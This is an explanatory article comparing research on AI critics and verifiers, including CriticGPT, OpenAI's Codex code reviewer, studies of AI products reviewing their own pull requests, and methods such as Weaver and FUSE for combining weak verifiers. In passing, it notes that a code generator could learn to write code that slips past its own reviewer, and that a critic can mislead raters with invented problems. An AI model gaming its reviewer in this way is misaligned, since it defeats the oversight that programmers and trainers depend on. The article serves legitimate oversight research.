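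## Did OpenAI's CriticGPT find more errors than people and than the model it checked?

OpenAI built CriticGPT to write critiques for people, whereas process reward models produce scores for a program to use. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, usually Python code, and comments on the passages it flags as flawed.

CriticGPT's advantage over the contractors OpenAI paid to review code is clearer than its advantage over ChatGPT, which wrote the code. On ChatGPT's naturally occurring mistakes, CriticGPT's critiques were more comprehensive than ChatGPT's only after OpenAI added a search step in addition to training.

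### Critiques of a model's own summaries

CriticGPT grew out of an experiment in self-checking. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI models on human examples of summarising what a text said about a given topic, judging whether a summary had a flaw, writing a critique that named the flaw, and rewriting the summary. In one example, a summary describes the setting of a story about a quiet king as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. The same weights learned all of these tasks, so the model was checking itself when it criticised its own summaries.

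The researchers asked labellers to find as many flaws as they could in each summary. Some worked alone, and others saw eight of the model's critiques. Those who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws.

Labellers might have accepted bad critiques, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Labellers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it. The people who wrote these summaries judged 71% of the critiques valid when labellers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra critiques were about as reliable as the others. On average, the model's critiques were still much less helpful than human ones.

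Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries had fewer and subtler flaws. But rewriting a summary several times without a critique and keeping the version that the model rated best seemed to work at least as well as using critiques to improve it.

Saunders and colleagues also measured how much worse a model was at explaining flaws than at detecting them. The model wrote two summaries for each question, and they tested two ways of choosing between them. To measure detection, they kept the summary the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. To measure explanation, they had the model critique each summary, had people judge whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and kept the summary with the less serious flaw. If choosing by detection gave better summaries, the model had probably detected some flaws that it failed to put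 into words.

On this task, choosing by detection gave better summaries than choosing by explanation, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) takes this as a sign that models know about some problems that they can't or don't articulate. Detection also did better on the logic problem 3SAT, but explanation did better on six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading comprehension.

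The gap is also hard to interpret. A model could correctly rate a summary as flawed without finding the flaw, for example because it recognises the style of a labeller who often makes mistakes. People also discarded invalid critiques but didn't correct the model's ratings, which gave explanation an advantage.

McAleese and colleagues later trained classifiers to tell whether a piece of code contained a planted bug. Critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time in the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. A yes-or-no detector's performance is therefore a poor guide to the most that a critic could find.

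### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Saunders's models learned to imitate human critiques. CriticGPT instead learned through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's outputs and the model learns to produce outputs they would rank highly. McAleese and colleagues first paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written.

In one example, the code has to make a list of n empty lists. ChatGPT's version creates n separate lists. The contractor changed it to repeat a single list n times, so all n entries refer to the same list and adding an item to one adds it to all of them. The code still looks reasonable, and its output looks correct until someone changes one of the lists.

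After planting a bug, the contractor described it as if they had found it in code review. They then ran a critic model on the code to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the team didn't enforce this rule strictly. The same contractor ranked three model-written critiques alongside their own description of the bug. Knowing about one real error made ranking easier, because the contractor could see which critiques had caught it. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse in automated evaluations.

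The team trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings. They then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

The final stage is a search that takes place each time CriticGPT reviews an answer. A program makes the critic begin a quotation from the code, which forces it to comment on something. The program samples four continuations, keeps the two with the highest reward scores, and makes the critic begin another quotation in each. After four rounds it has 28 critiques of various lengths, and it selects the one with the highest value of

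reward score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique quotes two passages and has a reward score of 1.5, while another quotes five and scores 0.9. With a length bonus of 0.1 per quoted passage, the short critique totals 1.7 and the long one 1.4, so the short one is selected. With a bonus of 0.3, the totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the long one is selected. A larger bonus leads to critiques that cover more problems but also make more false claims. Users can change this balance without retraining CriticGPT. In the main experiments, the selected critique quoted four passages on average.

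### Critiques that contractors preferred

Contractors rated four critiques side by side without knowing who or what had written each one. They did this for both planted bugs and natural bugs, which are ChatGPT mistakes that a contractor had already caught during OpenAI's ordinary labelling work.

| Critiques by | Compared with critiques by | Kind of bug | How often contractors preferred them |
|---|---|---|---|
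| CriticGPT | Contractors | Planted | More than 80% |
| CriticGPT | Contractors | Natural | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT | ChatGPT | Natural | 62.7% |
| Contractors with CriticGPT's help | Contractors | Natural | 60.4% |

The second and third rows show two different comparisons whose results both round to 63%, which is why OpenAI's accounts seem to disagree. The paper's abstract reports that contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives 63% as the preference for CriticGPT over ChatGPT. Both are correct, and the paper's appendix lists the two comparisons separately.

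The appendix gives 69% confidence intervals, which extend two or three percentage points on either side of each result on natural bugs. The usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide, and all three would still be entirely above 50%.

CriticGPT's lead over people was probably larger on planted bugs because those bugs resembled its training data and were harder for people to find. A person had already found each of the test's natural bugs, so they don't include the kinds of bugs people tend to miss.

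Preference also depends on style and length, so McAleese and colleagues separately checked whether each critique mentioned the planted bug. CriticGPT and prompted ChatGPT both caught far more of these bugs than the contractors did. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, typically spent about 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code. The test may even have favoured them, because contractors had tried to plant bugs that a critic model would sometimes miss.

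McAleese and colleagues think the contractors caught fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments. In the training data, human critiques of code with planted bugs averaged 126 tokens, and model critiques averaged 310. Some contractors also didn't know the Python libraries involved, and some bugs were very hard to spot. The researchers say other people could surely beat these models. The result therefore applies to the contractors who supplied OpenAI's training data, not to expert reviewers in general.

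### ChatGPT as its own reviewer

ChatGPT wrote the code in these tests, so asking it for a critique is close to having a model check its own work in a fresh prompt. CriticGPT and ChatGPT share a checkpoint, so any advantage CriticGPT has can't come from different pre-training. The natural bugs are the closest match to self-checking, because ChatGPT made those mistakes itself, while contractors added the planted ones.

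The 62.7% preference for CriticGPT over ChatGPT is therefore the paper's most direct evidence on whether a trained critic beats self-checking. OpenAI attributes this preference partly to CriticGPT making fewer trivial complaints and reporting fewer nonexistent problems. But the comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI updated ChatGPT over time and the paper doesn't specify whether the same version wrote and reviewed the code.

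The two models also used different amounts of computation. CriticGPT's search used a reward model trained for the purpose to choose among 28 critiques. Without the search, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural bugs, meaning it more often left out a clear and serious problem.

McAleese and colleagues give two reasons for this. Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT less likely to report a problem, so it made fewer false claims but also missed more real problems. OpenAI had also trained the production version of ChatGPT with much more computation and data than CriticGPT. CriticGPT had also learned to ignore many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. When people choose which mistakes to plant, a critic may learn to look mainly for the kinds they think of.

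The search alone doesn't explain CriticGPT's advantage, though. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the same search and the critic's reward model, its critiques covered more problems but still contained more false claims than CriticGPT's. They also trained a version of ChatGPT on less data, with a setup more like CriticGPT's. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without search found more real problems than this version and made fewer false claims. This is the fairest test of the critic training, but it compares CriticGPT with a weakened generator, not the one people were using.

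The researchers also trained critics of many sizes, using up to as much pre-training computation as GPT-4, and measured how often each missed a planted bug. If ChatGPT's trend continued beyond GPT-4, a prompted ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training computation to equal CriticGPT without search. This extrapolation, which McAleese and colleagues call naive, applies only to the kind of bug that CriticGPT had trained on and leaves out several months of human labelling. The figure would presumably be much lower for natural bugs, where ChatGPT could be more comprehensive than the critic without search.

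### False alarms and human help

A critic can raise its recall, the share of real problems it reports, by making more claims, but this can lower its precision, the share of its claims that are correct. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more problems also caught more real ones. High recall alone is therefore weak evidence that a critic is useful.

One of CriticGPT's reviews found a real bug and also raised a false alarm. The code was supposed to open files only if they were inside a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in a folder called "/safedir-old". The review pointed out this security hole. It also listed as a problem that the code opened files only for reading, although the task hadn't asked for anything else, and said that all the issues needed fixing.

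CriticGPT and ChatGPT both invented problems and raised trivial ones much more often than people did, though CriticGPT did so less often. Contractors who worked from a draft critique by CriticGPT often deleted its comments or left them unchanged, and less often edited them or added their own.

The human-model teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and made fewer false claims. The search can also reduce false claims, but only by giving up some coverage, and the teams achieved a better balance than CriticGPT could at any setting. Contractors preferred the teams' critiques to those by people working alone 60.4% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's to those by people working alone 62.8% of the time. Given the margins of error, adding a person to CriticGPT had no clear effect on how often contractors preferred the critiques.

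### Answers that contractors had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT, without search, on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code, so they were unlike the critic's training data. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with access to the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that CriticGPT had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly low ratings.

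The gap between 24% and 6% overstates how much the critiques helped, because the two figures seem to have different denominators. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. If it reported problems in half of all answers, 24% of those would be 12% of the total. The paper doesn't give the share of answers that CriticGPT flagged.

CriticGPT may also have produced some of the 24% by persuading reviewers that good answers were bad. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing an invented problem. Having contractors re-rate the flagged answers without the critiques would have shown how much of the difference came from the critiques rather than from CriticGPT picking out weaker answers. Even so, the researchers report finding hundreds of errors this way, so the critic was useful outside code.

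### When a test suite decides who is right

Most of these results depend on contractors judging whether a critique is correct. For a more objective measure, the researchers ran an experiment in which they gave contractors two solutions to a hard programming-competition problem, one that had passed the official tests and one that had failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to identify the correct solution and couldn't run the code.

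In the paper's most direct test of whether a critic helps people reach the right verdict, critiques didn't significantly improve people's accuracy. But the critic was an early version that wrote a single critique without search, while the researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to get correct solutions to such hard problems. A critic given a similar amount of computation might have helped.

The main evaluations used much easier material. In the training data, ChatGPT's answers averaged roughly 300 to 400 tokens, and each was a single piece of code with no other files for the critic to consult. McAleese and colleagues didn't study bugs spread across many lines, which are harder to locate and explain in one comment.

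OpenAI built CriticGPT to improve the ratings it uses to train its models. McAleese and colleagues assumed that if contractors catch more bugs, the models trained on their ratings will write better code. They did not test this because they considered it too expensive to train models with and without the critic's help. They acknowledge that the assumption could fail, because a critic that repeats the same kind of mistake could consistently bias the ratings. A model can learn a consistent bias more easily than people's scattered errors.

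### From short answers to whole projects

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its coding models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The reviewer checks pull requests in real software projects. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer or an AI agent proposes to add to a project.

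This reviewer can search the whole project and run code, whereas earlier ones usually saw only the changed lines and perhaps some surrounding code. Suppose a pull request makes a function return a list instead of a single value. The new function may be correct on its own, but any other file that relies on getting a single value will stop working, and a reviewer that can't see those files can't tell whether any exist.

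GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the project and could run code than when it saw only the code changes. Training it for code review improved the results further. OpenAI reports these comparisons in plots, based on human ratings of comments on popular open-source projects.

With CriticGPT, the search settings controlled the balance between precision and recall. Trębacz and colleagues put precision first, because programmers ignore or turn off a reviewer that keeps bothering them with false alarms. In their account, a comment is worth making if its expected value is positive:

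expected value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a minor bug saves an hour, checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes the equivalent of another 20 minutes through lost trust and unnecessary work. The comment is worth making only if it has at least a 37.5% chance of being right. If catching the bug would save ten hours, a chance of about 5% is enough. A good reviewer should therefore require less certainty to report a catastrophic bug than a minor one.

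Checking a comment can take much longer than 10 minutes. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, says she decided that a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour's work that it was right. She adds that even experienced engineers find it hard to judge comments on code they don't maintain. The people who rated Codex's and CriticGPT's comments may therefore have marked some correct ones as false alarms.

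For training a code generator, Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite balance. An automatic check used during training can be oversensitive because no programmer has to read its warnings, and it can use extra information about what the task required. They therefore treat the reviewer for programmers and the reward for training as separate tools. OpenAI designed CriticGPT to help with training data, so tolerating false alarms may have made more sense there than in everyday code review.

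### Codex reviewing Codex

The same underlying model generates and reviews code in Codex. By the definition used here, a Codex review of Codex's code is self-checking, although the model was specially trained to review. The Codex reviewer, OpenAI's successor to CriticGPT, is less separate from the model it checks than CriticGPT was, because CriticGPT had its own weights.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself in the cloud. Authors changed their code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective in both cases and infer that using the same model to write and review code hasn't seriously weakened oversight.

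The difference is fairly small, but the two figures can't establish whether it matters that the same model wrote and reviewed the code. They cover only the comments that the reviewer made, so they would stay the same if it missed many more bugs in Codex's code than in human code. An author may also change code in response to a wrong comment or ignore a correct one. People who leave a whole task to Codex may respond to comments differently from people who wrote the code themselves. Comparing the results with a different model's reviews of the same pull requests would be a much better test, but OpenAI doesn't report how a different model performed on them.

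Another experiment measured GPT-5.1-Codex's recall on problems that an earlier reviewer had found in OpenAI's code and that people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, the model found a large share of the serious problems. But its recall was lower on code by Codex than on code by people, and recall on code by Codex also fell faster as the researchers reduced the reasoning budget.

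Trębacz and colleagues don't establish why, but they suggest a possible "distributional shift in verification difficulty", meaning that the bugs in the two kinds of code may not be equally hard to find. That would make sense if Codex catches its simpler mistakes while it writes, because a quick check would then miss the bugs that remain but could still find some in human code.

Weaknesses shared by the reviewer and the generator could produce the same pattern. If the reviewer makes the same mistaken assumption that led the generator to write the bug, it may need a long chain of reasoning to correct it. Earlier work on models' preference for their own errors makes this plausible. The Codex experiment can't separate the two explanations, but running a comparable model from another developer on the same code, with the same budgets, would help. If that model's recall also fell faster on Codex's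 code, the bugs would probably be harder for any reviewer. Otherwise, the shared model would be the more likely cause.

The experiment also can't detect problems that every version of the reviewer misses, because the set contains only problems that an earlier version found. If Codex reviewers miss the same kinds of problems as the Codex generator, the test would overestimate recall on Codex's code in particular.

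Trębacz also warns that a generator could learn to write code that gets past its own reviewer, and that using one model for both tasks increases this risk. Programmers may come to treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. OpenAI tracks how many problems still get through, and Trębacz said in late 2025 that overreliance wasn't yet a prominent problem.

### Evidence from public projects

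Independent studies from 2026 are less favourable to AI code review in general. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Programmers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. The adopted AI suggestions also increased code size and complexity more than the adopted human ones did.

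The 16.6% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's report that authors change their code after about half of Codex's comments. Zhong and colleagues counted proposed code that programmers adopted, while OpenAI counted any change in response to a comment, even if it solved the problem differently. Zhong and colleagues' data also combine many products, and OpenAI's engineers may give more attention to their own company's reviewer than volunteers give to a bot. A low adoption rate could mean that the suggestions were poor or that people didn't engage with them, since between 85% and 87% of the reviews that AI agents started ended after the first comment.

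Nearly all the AI reviews in this study were of human-written code. Agents reviewed code written by agents in only 928 conversations, and in 94% of those the agent was reviewing its own code, which leaves too few reviews by a different agent for a useful comparison.

In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) collected a much larger sample of pull requests by AI agents from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. Of the 248,641 that had at least one AI review, 208,145 had a review by the product that wrote the code and 45,269 had one by a different product. Some had both. When an AI product reviewed a pull request by Codex, the reviewer was Codex itself 54.1% of the time. For GitHub's Copilot, the figure was 95.7%. AI products therefore commonly review their own code, though a product may use more than one underlying model.

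Three of the four products that both wrote and reviewed code left 58% to 65% more comments per pull request, on average, when reviewing their own code. A small number of pull requests with many comments accounted for most of the difference, so it may not mean that the products were stricter with their own work. The study also didn't check whether the comments were correct or how many bugs the reviewers missed.

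The code may explain some of the variation. CodeRabbit, a product that only reviews code, suggested restructuring more often in pull requests by Claude Code than in those by Copilot (35.0% against 10.5%). A difference in comments between self-review and review by another product could likewise come from the kinds of changes each one covers.

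## Can several weak verifiers be combined into a strong one?

Verifiers may disagree about an answer, just as AI products reviewing the same pull request may leave conflicting comments, so a system that uses several verifiers has to decide which to believe. Different verifiers miss different errors, so a group might judge better than any of its members. But verifiers also differ in quality, and two poor ones can outvote a good one.

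### One vote for each verifier

In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) gave every verifier an equal vote. Their system samples 16 answers, has several "aspect verifiers" approve or reject each one, and returns the answer with the most approvals. An aspect verifier is a language model, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o-mini, prompted with instructions on what to check and how.

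In one example, five aspect verifiers judged a wrong solution to a competition maths problem, and three found the mistake. Another approved the solution without working through it. The fifth, which had to check unit conversions, also approved it because the problem had no units. The vote correctly rejected the solution, but the unit check counted as much as a careful check of the maths.

Across eight generators and four benchmarks, the aspect verifiers beat majority voting in 25 of 32 comparisons and a trained reward model in 21. Many of these leads are small, and each test used only 100 or 300 questions. The verifiers beat majority voting on all four benchmarks with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the generator, but on none with GPT-4o.

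For each benchmark, Lifshitz and colleagues kept only the subset of verifiers that worked best on validation questions with known answers, in effect giving the others zero weight.

### Why a good verifier should count for more

Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, a system that estimates each verifier's accuracy and weights its verdicts accordingly. Suppose 40% of a generator's answers are correct and three verifiers judge them. A verifier's false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, or 1 − TNR, where TNR is its true negative rate.

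| Verifier | TPR | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Weaver calculates the probability that an answer is correct given all the verdicts on it, which statisticians call the posterior:

posterior = p × R / (p × R + (1 − p) × W)

Here p is the share of all answers that are correct. R is the probability of getting these verdicts on a correct answer, calculated by multiplying the TPR of each verifier that accepted the answer and 1 − TPR for each that rejected it. W is the probability of getting the same verdicts on a wrong answer, calculated the same way but with false-accept rates in place of TPRs.

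| Accepted by | p × R | (1 − p) × W | Posterior | Plain average of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.043 | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.054 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| B and C only | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.017 | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.084 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

The plain average gives a higher score to the answer that B and C accepted, although that answer is much less likely to be correct. A accepts nine out of ten correct answers, so its rejection is strong evidence against an answer. C's approval is very weak evidence for an answer, because C accepts half of all wrong answers.

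Multiplying the rates is valid only if the verifiers are conditionally independent, meaning that once you know whether an answer is correct, knowing one verifier's verdict doesn't help predict another's. Weaver uses up to 33 verifiers, and this assumption lets it work with two rates per verifier instead of a probability for each of more than eight billion possible combinations of verdicts.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

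With enough labelled answers, anyone could measure these rates directly. Weaver instead infers them from how often the verifiers agree. Verifiers that respond to the same truth should agree more often than chance, and the better they are, the larger the excess. If d is a verifier's TPR minus its false-accept rate, conditional independence implies that

P(A and B both accept) − P(A accepts) × P(B accepts) = p × (1 − p) × d(A) × d(B)

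In the example, p × (1 − p) is 0.24, and the verifiers accept 54%, 52% and 54% of all answers. Their agreement would look like this:

| Pair | Both accept | Expected by chance | Excess | Excess ÷ 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 32.4% | 28.1% | 4.32 points | 0.18 |
| A and C | 30.6% | 29.2% | 1.44 points | 0.06 |
| B and C | 28.8% | 28.1% | 0.72 points | 0.03 |

The last column gives the products d(A) × d(B), d(A) × d(C) and d(B) × d(C). Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives d(A)² = 0.36, so d(A) is 0.6. Combined with A's overall acceptance rate of 54%, this gives a TPR of 0.9 and a false-accept rate of 0.3, without any labels on individual answers. A and C accept the same share of answers, so only the pattern of agreement shows that A is the better verifier.

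The same data would fit if d were −0.6 for A and negative for the others, which would mean all three did worse than chance, so the method has to assume that most verifiers do better than chance. With more verifiers and a limited number of answers, no set of rates fits every pair exactly, so Weaver searches for the set that comes closest.

Weaver still needs labels for about 1% of the questions, or five to ten per benchmark. It uses them to estimate p and to help set the threshold at which a reward model's score counts as acceptance. Weaver also discards some verifiers that accept nearly everything or nearly nothing. In one test, average accuracy was 79.4% with all the verifiers and 85.2% after discarding both kinds.

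### Weaver's results

In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question. The verifiers were language models prompted to judge answers and open reward models, some of them PRMs. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, that Saad-Falcon and colleagues report. For comparison, it includes o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which answered each question once.

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
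|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| Majority voting | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Self-verification | 78.1 | 43.1 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 66.9 |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 | 88.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | 81.3 | 47.8 | 84.1 | 72.6 | 71.6 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
| o3-mini, one answer | 94.4 | 74.0 | 92.2 | 86.0 | 86.7 |
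| Perfect verifier (Pass@100) | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 |

Weaver beat majority voting by 15.5 percentage points on average and closed most of the generation-verification gap. The largest improvement was on GPQA Diamond, an especially hard subset of GPQA, where accuracy rose from 47.4% with majority voting to 72.1% with Weaver.

The perfect verifier scores only 92.0% on MMLU Pro, so the ceiling there is easier to approach than it looks. On multiple-choice tests, Pass@100 also includes lucky guesses. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller generator in the same study, answered 28.3% of GPQA questions correctly with one sample, barely better than guessing among four options. Its Pass@100 was still 95.2%, because a model that picks different options over 100 attempts will nearly always choose the right one at least once.

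### How much the weights add

Weaver and the plain average used different sets of verifiers, so the gap between their results doesn't isolate the effect of weighting. The plain average used ten reward models with high scores on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, while Weaver used a larger pool that included prompted judges.

Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *FUSE*. They reran Weaver on its published data with the published code, and compared it with a plain average over all the verifiers, logistic regression, and their own method, FUSE. FUSE combines verifiers without labels. Logistic regression is a standard way to learn weights from labelled examples, and both it and Weaver had labels for 5% of the questions.

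| Benchmark (Llama 3.3 70B) | Majority voting | Plain average | Weaver | Logistic regression | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.4 | 60.1 | 66.4 | 69.3 | 66.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.5 | 57.6 | 64.1 | 63.3 | 64.4 |
| MATH500 | 82.4 | 92.4 | 93.4 | 96.2 | 92.8 |
| MMLU College | 84.1 | 92.4 | 94.9 | 93.1 | 94.1 |
| MMLU Pro | 74.4 | 87.0 | 90.2 | 91.8 | 91.4 |

The plain average did far better here than in the original paper. Without GPQA Diamond, which is already part of GPQA, the averages are 72.1% for majority voting, 83.0% for the plain average and 86.2% for Weaver. About three-quarters of Weaver's gain over majority voting therefore came from consulting many verifiers, and the rest from weighting and filtering them. Logistic regression averaged 87.6%, so Weaver's estimates from agreement had no advantage when labels for 5% of questions were available.

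The case for Weaver is stronger when fewer labels are available. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that logistic regression trained on labels for 1% of questions scored 70.5% on MATH500 and 72.1% on MMLU Pro, far below Weaver.

The rerun also casts doubt on Weaver's original GPQA score of 72.1%. Weaver scored 66.4% in the rerun, and one of the original paper's own appendix tables gives the same figure. The original column is labelled "GPQA Diamond" but appears to cover the larger GPQA set, because its figures for a first sample, majority voting and Pass@100 match those that Lee and colleagues give for GPQA. Lee and colleagues say the published code revealed several typos in the original tables. With the lower score, Weaver's average drops from just above the 86.7% reported for o3-mini to just below it.

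Weighting was less reliable with the 8-billion-parameter generator and verifiers of similar size. In the rerun, Weaver beat the plain average by 9.3 points on GPQA, tied with it on MMLU Pro, and did slightly worse on MATH500. When Lee's team mixed questions from all five sets, Weaver trailed the plain average by 1.1 points with the larger generator and 2.9 with the smaller one. A verifier may be good at maths and poor at biology, so a single estimate of its accuracy would be too low for maths and too high for biology.

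### Which results depend on test labels

In an appendix to the Weaver paper, Saad-Falcon and colleagues group questions by difficulty and fit a separate model to each group. They measure difficulty by the share of sampled answers that are correct, which they calculate from the reference answers to the test questions. They acknowledge this use of test labels by calling it an oracle setting. A deployed system wouldn't have those labels.

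The main results appear to depend little on this grouping. One appendix table lists the 87.7% average as the result without groups, and the best result from a search over groups and thresholds as 88.7%. For the smaller generator, the search raised the average from 70.0% to 74.8%, but that improvement is weak evidence of how well Weaver would do on new questions. The tables are inconsistent on MMLU Pro, however. One gives 90.2% without grouping, while another gives 88.4% without it and 90.2% with two groups, so grouping might have slightly raised that score.

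The claim that 1% of the labels is enough is also less certain than it sounds. Weaver averaged 84.5% when the researchers used 1% of the data to estimate the share of correct answers, and 87.5% when they used 5%. With only five or ten questions, a few unusually easy or hard ones can distort this estimate.

### What happens when verifiers share mistakes

Weaver's formula treats each verdict as independent evidence, even when the verifiers are closely related models. In the earlier example, B's acceptance of an answer raises the probability that it is correct from 40% to 54%. If a system adds four copies of B and counts their verdicts as independent, the calculated probability rises to 92%, although the copies add no information.

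Shared mistakes can also make the accuracy estimates badly wrong. If an exact copy of B replaces C, B and its copy always agree. The earlier calculation then gives about 1 for d(B), the value for a perfect verifier, and about 0.18 for d(A) instead of 0.6. A is the best verifier in the group, but it now looks nearly useless because it disagrees with two identical poor ones.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of only about 0.03 between the larger verifiers' scores and take this as a sign of diversity. But that average is poor evidence of conditional independence. Scores from good verifiers should be positively correlated, because they all depend on whether the answer is correct. An average near zero could also result from strong positive and negative correlations that cancel out.

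Lee and colleagues found strong correlations of both kinds among the reward models in this data, even when they looked only at correct answers or only at wrong ones. An older statistical method they tried, which assumes full conditional independence, did worse than a plain average in seven of ten settings. Weaver also relies on that assumption but discards poor verifiers first. This seems to reduce the correlations among the rest, which may explain why Weaver does better.

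FUSE relies less on the verifiers being independent. For each group of three verifiers, it measures how far their agreement departs from what independence would produce. It then turns scores into verdicts using thresholds chosen to reduce this departure. For each answer, it estimates the probability of correctness from every group of three and averages the results, so similar verdicts can't multiply into near-certainty as they do in Weaver's formula. It uses these estimates in place of labels to learn how to weight the original scores. In the rerun with the larger generator, FUSE roughly matched Weaver without any labels.

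*FUSE* also includes a case where a plain average was hard to improve on. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, wrote 50 answers to each of 123 questions adapted from problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Nine open models, including the generator, judged the answers. Most were only slightly better than chance, but the nine were about equally good and nearly independent, so weighting had little to correct. The plain average and FUSE both scored 63.8%, beating the best single verifier at 59.7%. Weaver scored 62.1%, only two questions behind, and majority voting scored 57.7%.

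### Hard questions with few correct answers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues say that Weaver has trouble selecting correct answers on AIMO 2024, a set of difficult competition maths problems, because there are so few to choose from. Only 10.3% of the 8-billion-parameter generator's answers were correct, and on 72.2% of the problems the generator was right in at most about one attempt in ten.

The three verifiers in the earlier example unanimously accept 37.8% of correct answers and 6% of wrong ones. If 40 out of 100 answers are correct, they accept about 15 correct and 4 wrong answers, so an accepted answer is right 81% of the time. If only 10 are correct, they accept about 4 correct and 5 wrong answers, and an accepted answer is right 41% of the time. False acceptances therefore limit how much sampling more answers can help, however the verifiers are combined.

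Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that generating more answers improved Weaver's results on these problems by adding more correct answers to the pool. Better verifiers would also help, but newer models don't necessarily solve the problem.

Lee and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro Preview write 50 answers to each of 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, judged the answers. The researchers had kept only questions with at least one correct answer among the 50, so a perfect verifier would have scored 100%.

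Choosing an answer at random scored 52.1%, compared with 51.2% for Weaver, 51.4% for the plain average, 53.5% for GPT-5.2 alone and 54.3% for FUSE. FUSE's gain over random choice was only about 14 questions. The verifiers were positively correlated, and four of the stronger ones formed a distinct block. On questions this hard, they may have been wrong for the same reasons.

### Did self-checking get a fair test?

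Weaver's reported average is more than 20 points higher than self-verification's, but this doesn't show that a group of separate verifiers is that much better than self-checking. If the four benchmark scores for self-verification are right, they average 68.2%, not the reported 66.9%. The corrected average is almost the same as the 68.4% from taking the first sample, so the self-check barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

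This baseline follows the method Zhao and colleagues used to raise Gemini 1.5 Pro's score well above majority voting. Llama 3.3 70B may be a worse checker than Gemini. But Zhao's team collected up to 50 verdicts on each answer, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe the baseline's prompts but not how many verdicts each answer received. If Llama judged each answer only once, it used far less computation than Weaver's pool of verifiers.

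This experiment also doesn't cleanly separate self-checking from verification by other models. In the Multi-Agent Verification baseline, Llama 3.3 70B was every aspect verifier, so the generator was again checking its own work. That baseline averaged 71.6%, slightly below majority voting. Weaver's pool also includes Llama 3.3 70B as a judge, so part of Weaver's score could come from self-checking.

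A better test would collect as many verdicts from Llama 3.3 70B as from the whole pool and average each set. A smaller experiment by Saad-Falcon and colleagues suggests the pool would do better. Over MATH500, GPQA and MMLU Pro, the best prompted judge averaged 76.9% with one verdict per answer and 75.4% with five verdicts from different prompts, while the five best judges together averaged 81.3%. The best reward model averaged 78.2% with one prompt and 77.0% with five, while five reward models together averaged 82.3%. The researchers seem to have used the reference answers to pick the best verifiers, which would inflate the scores of both the single verifier and the group.

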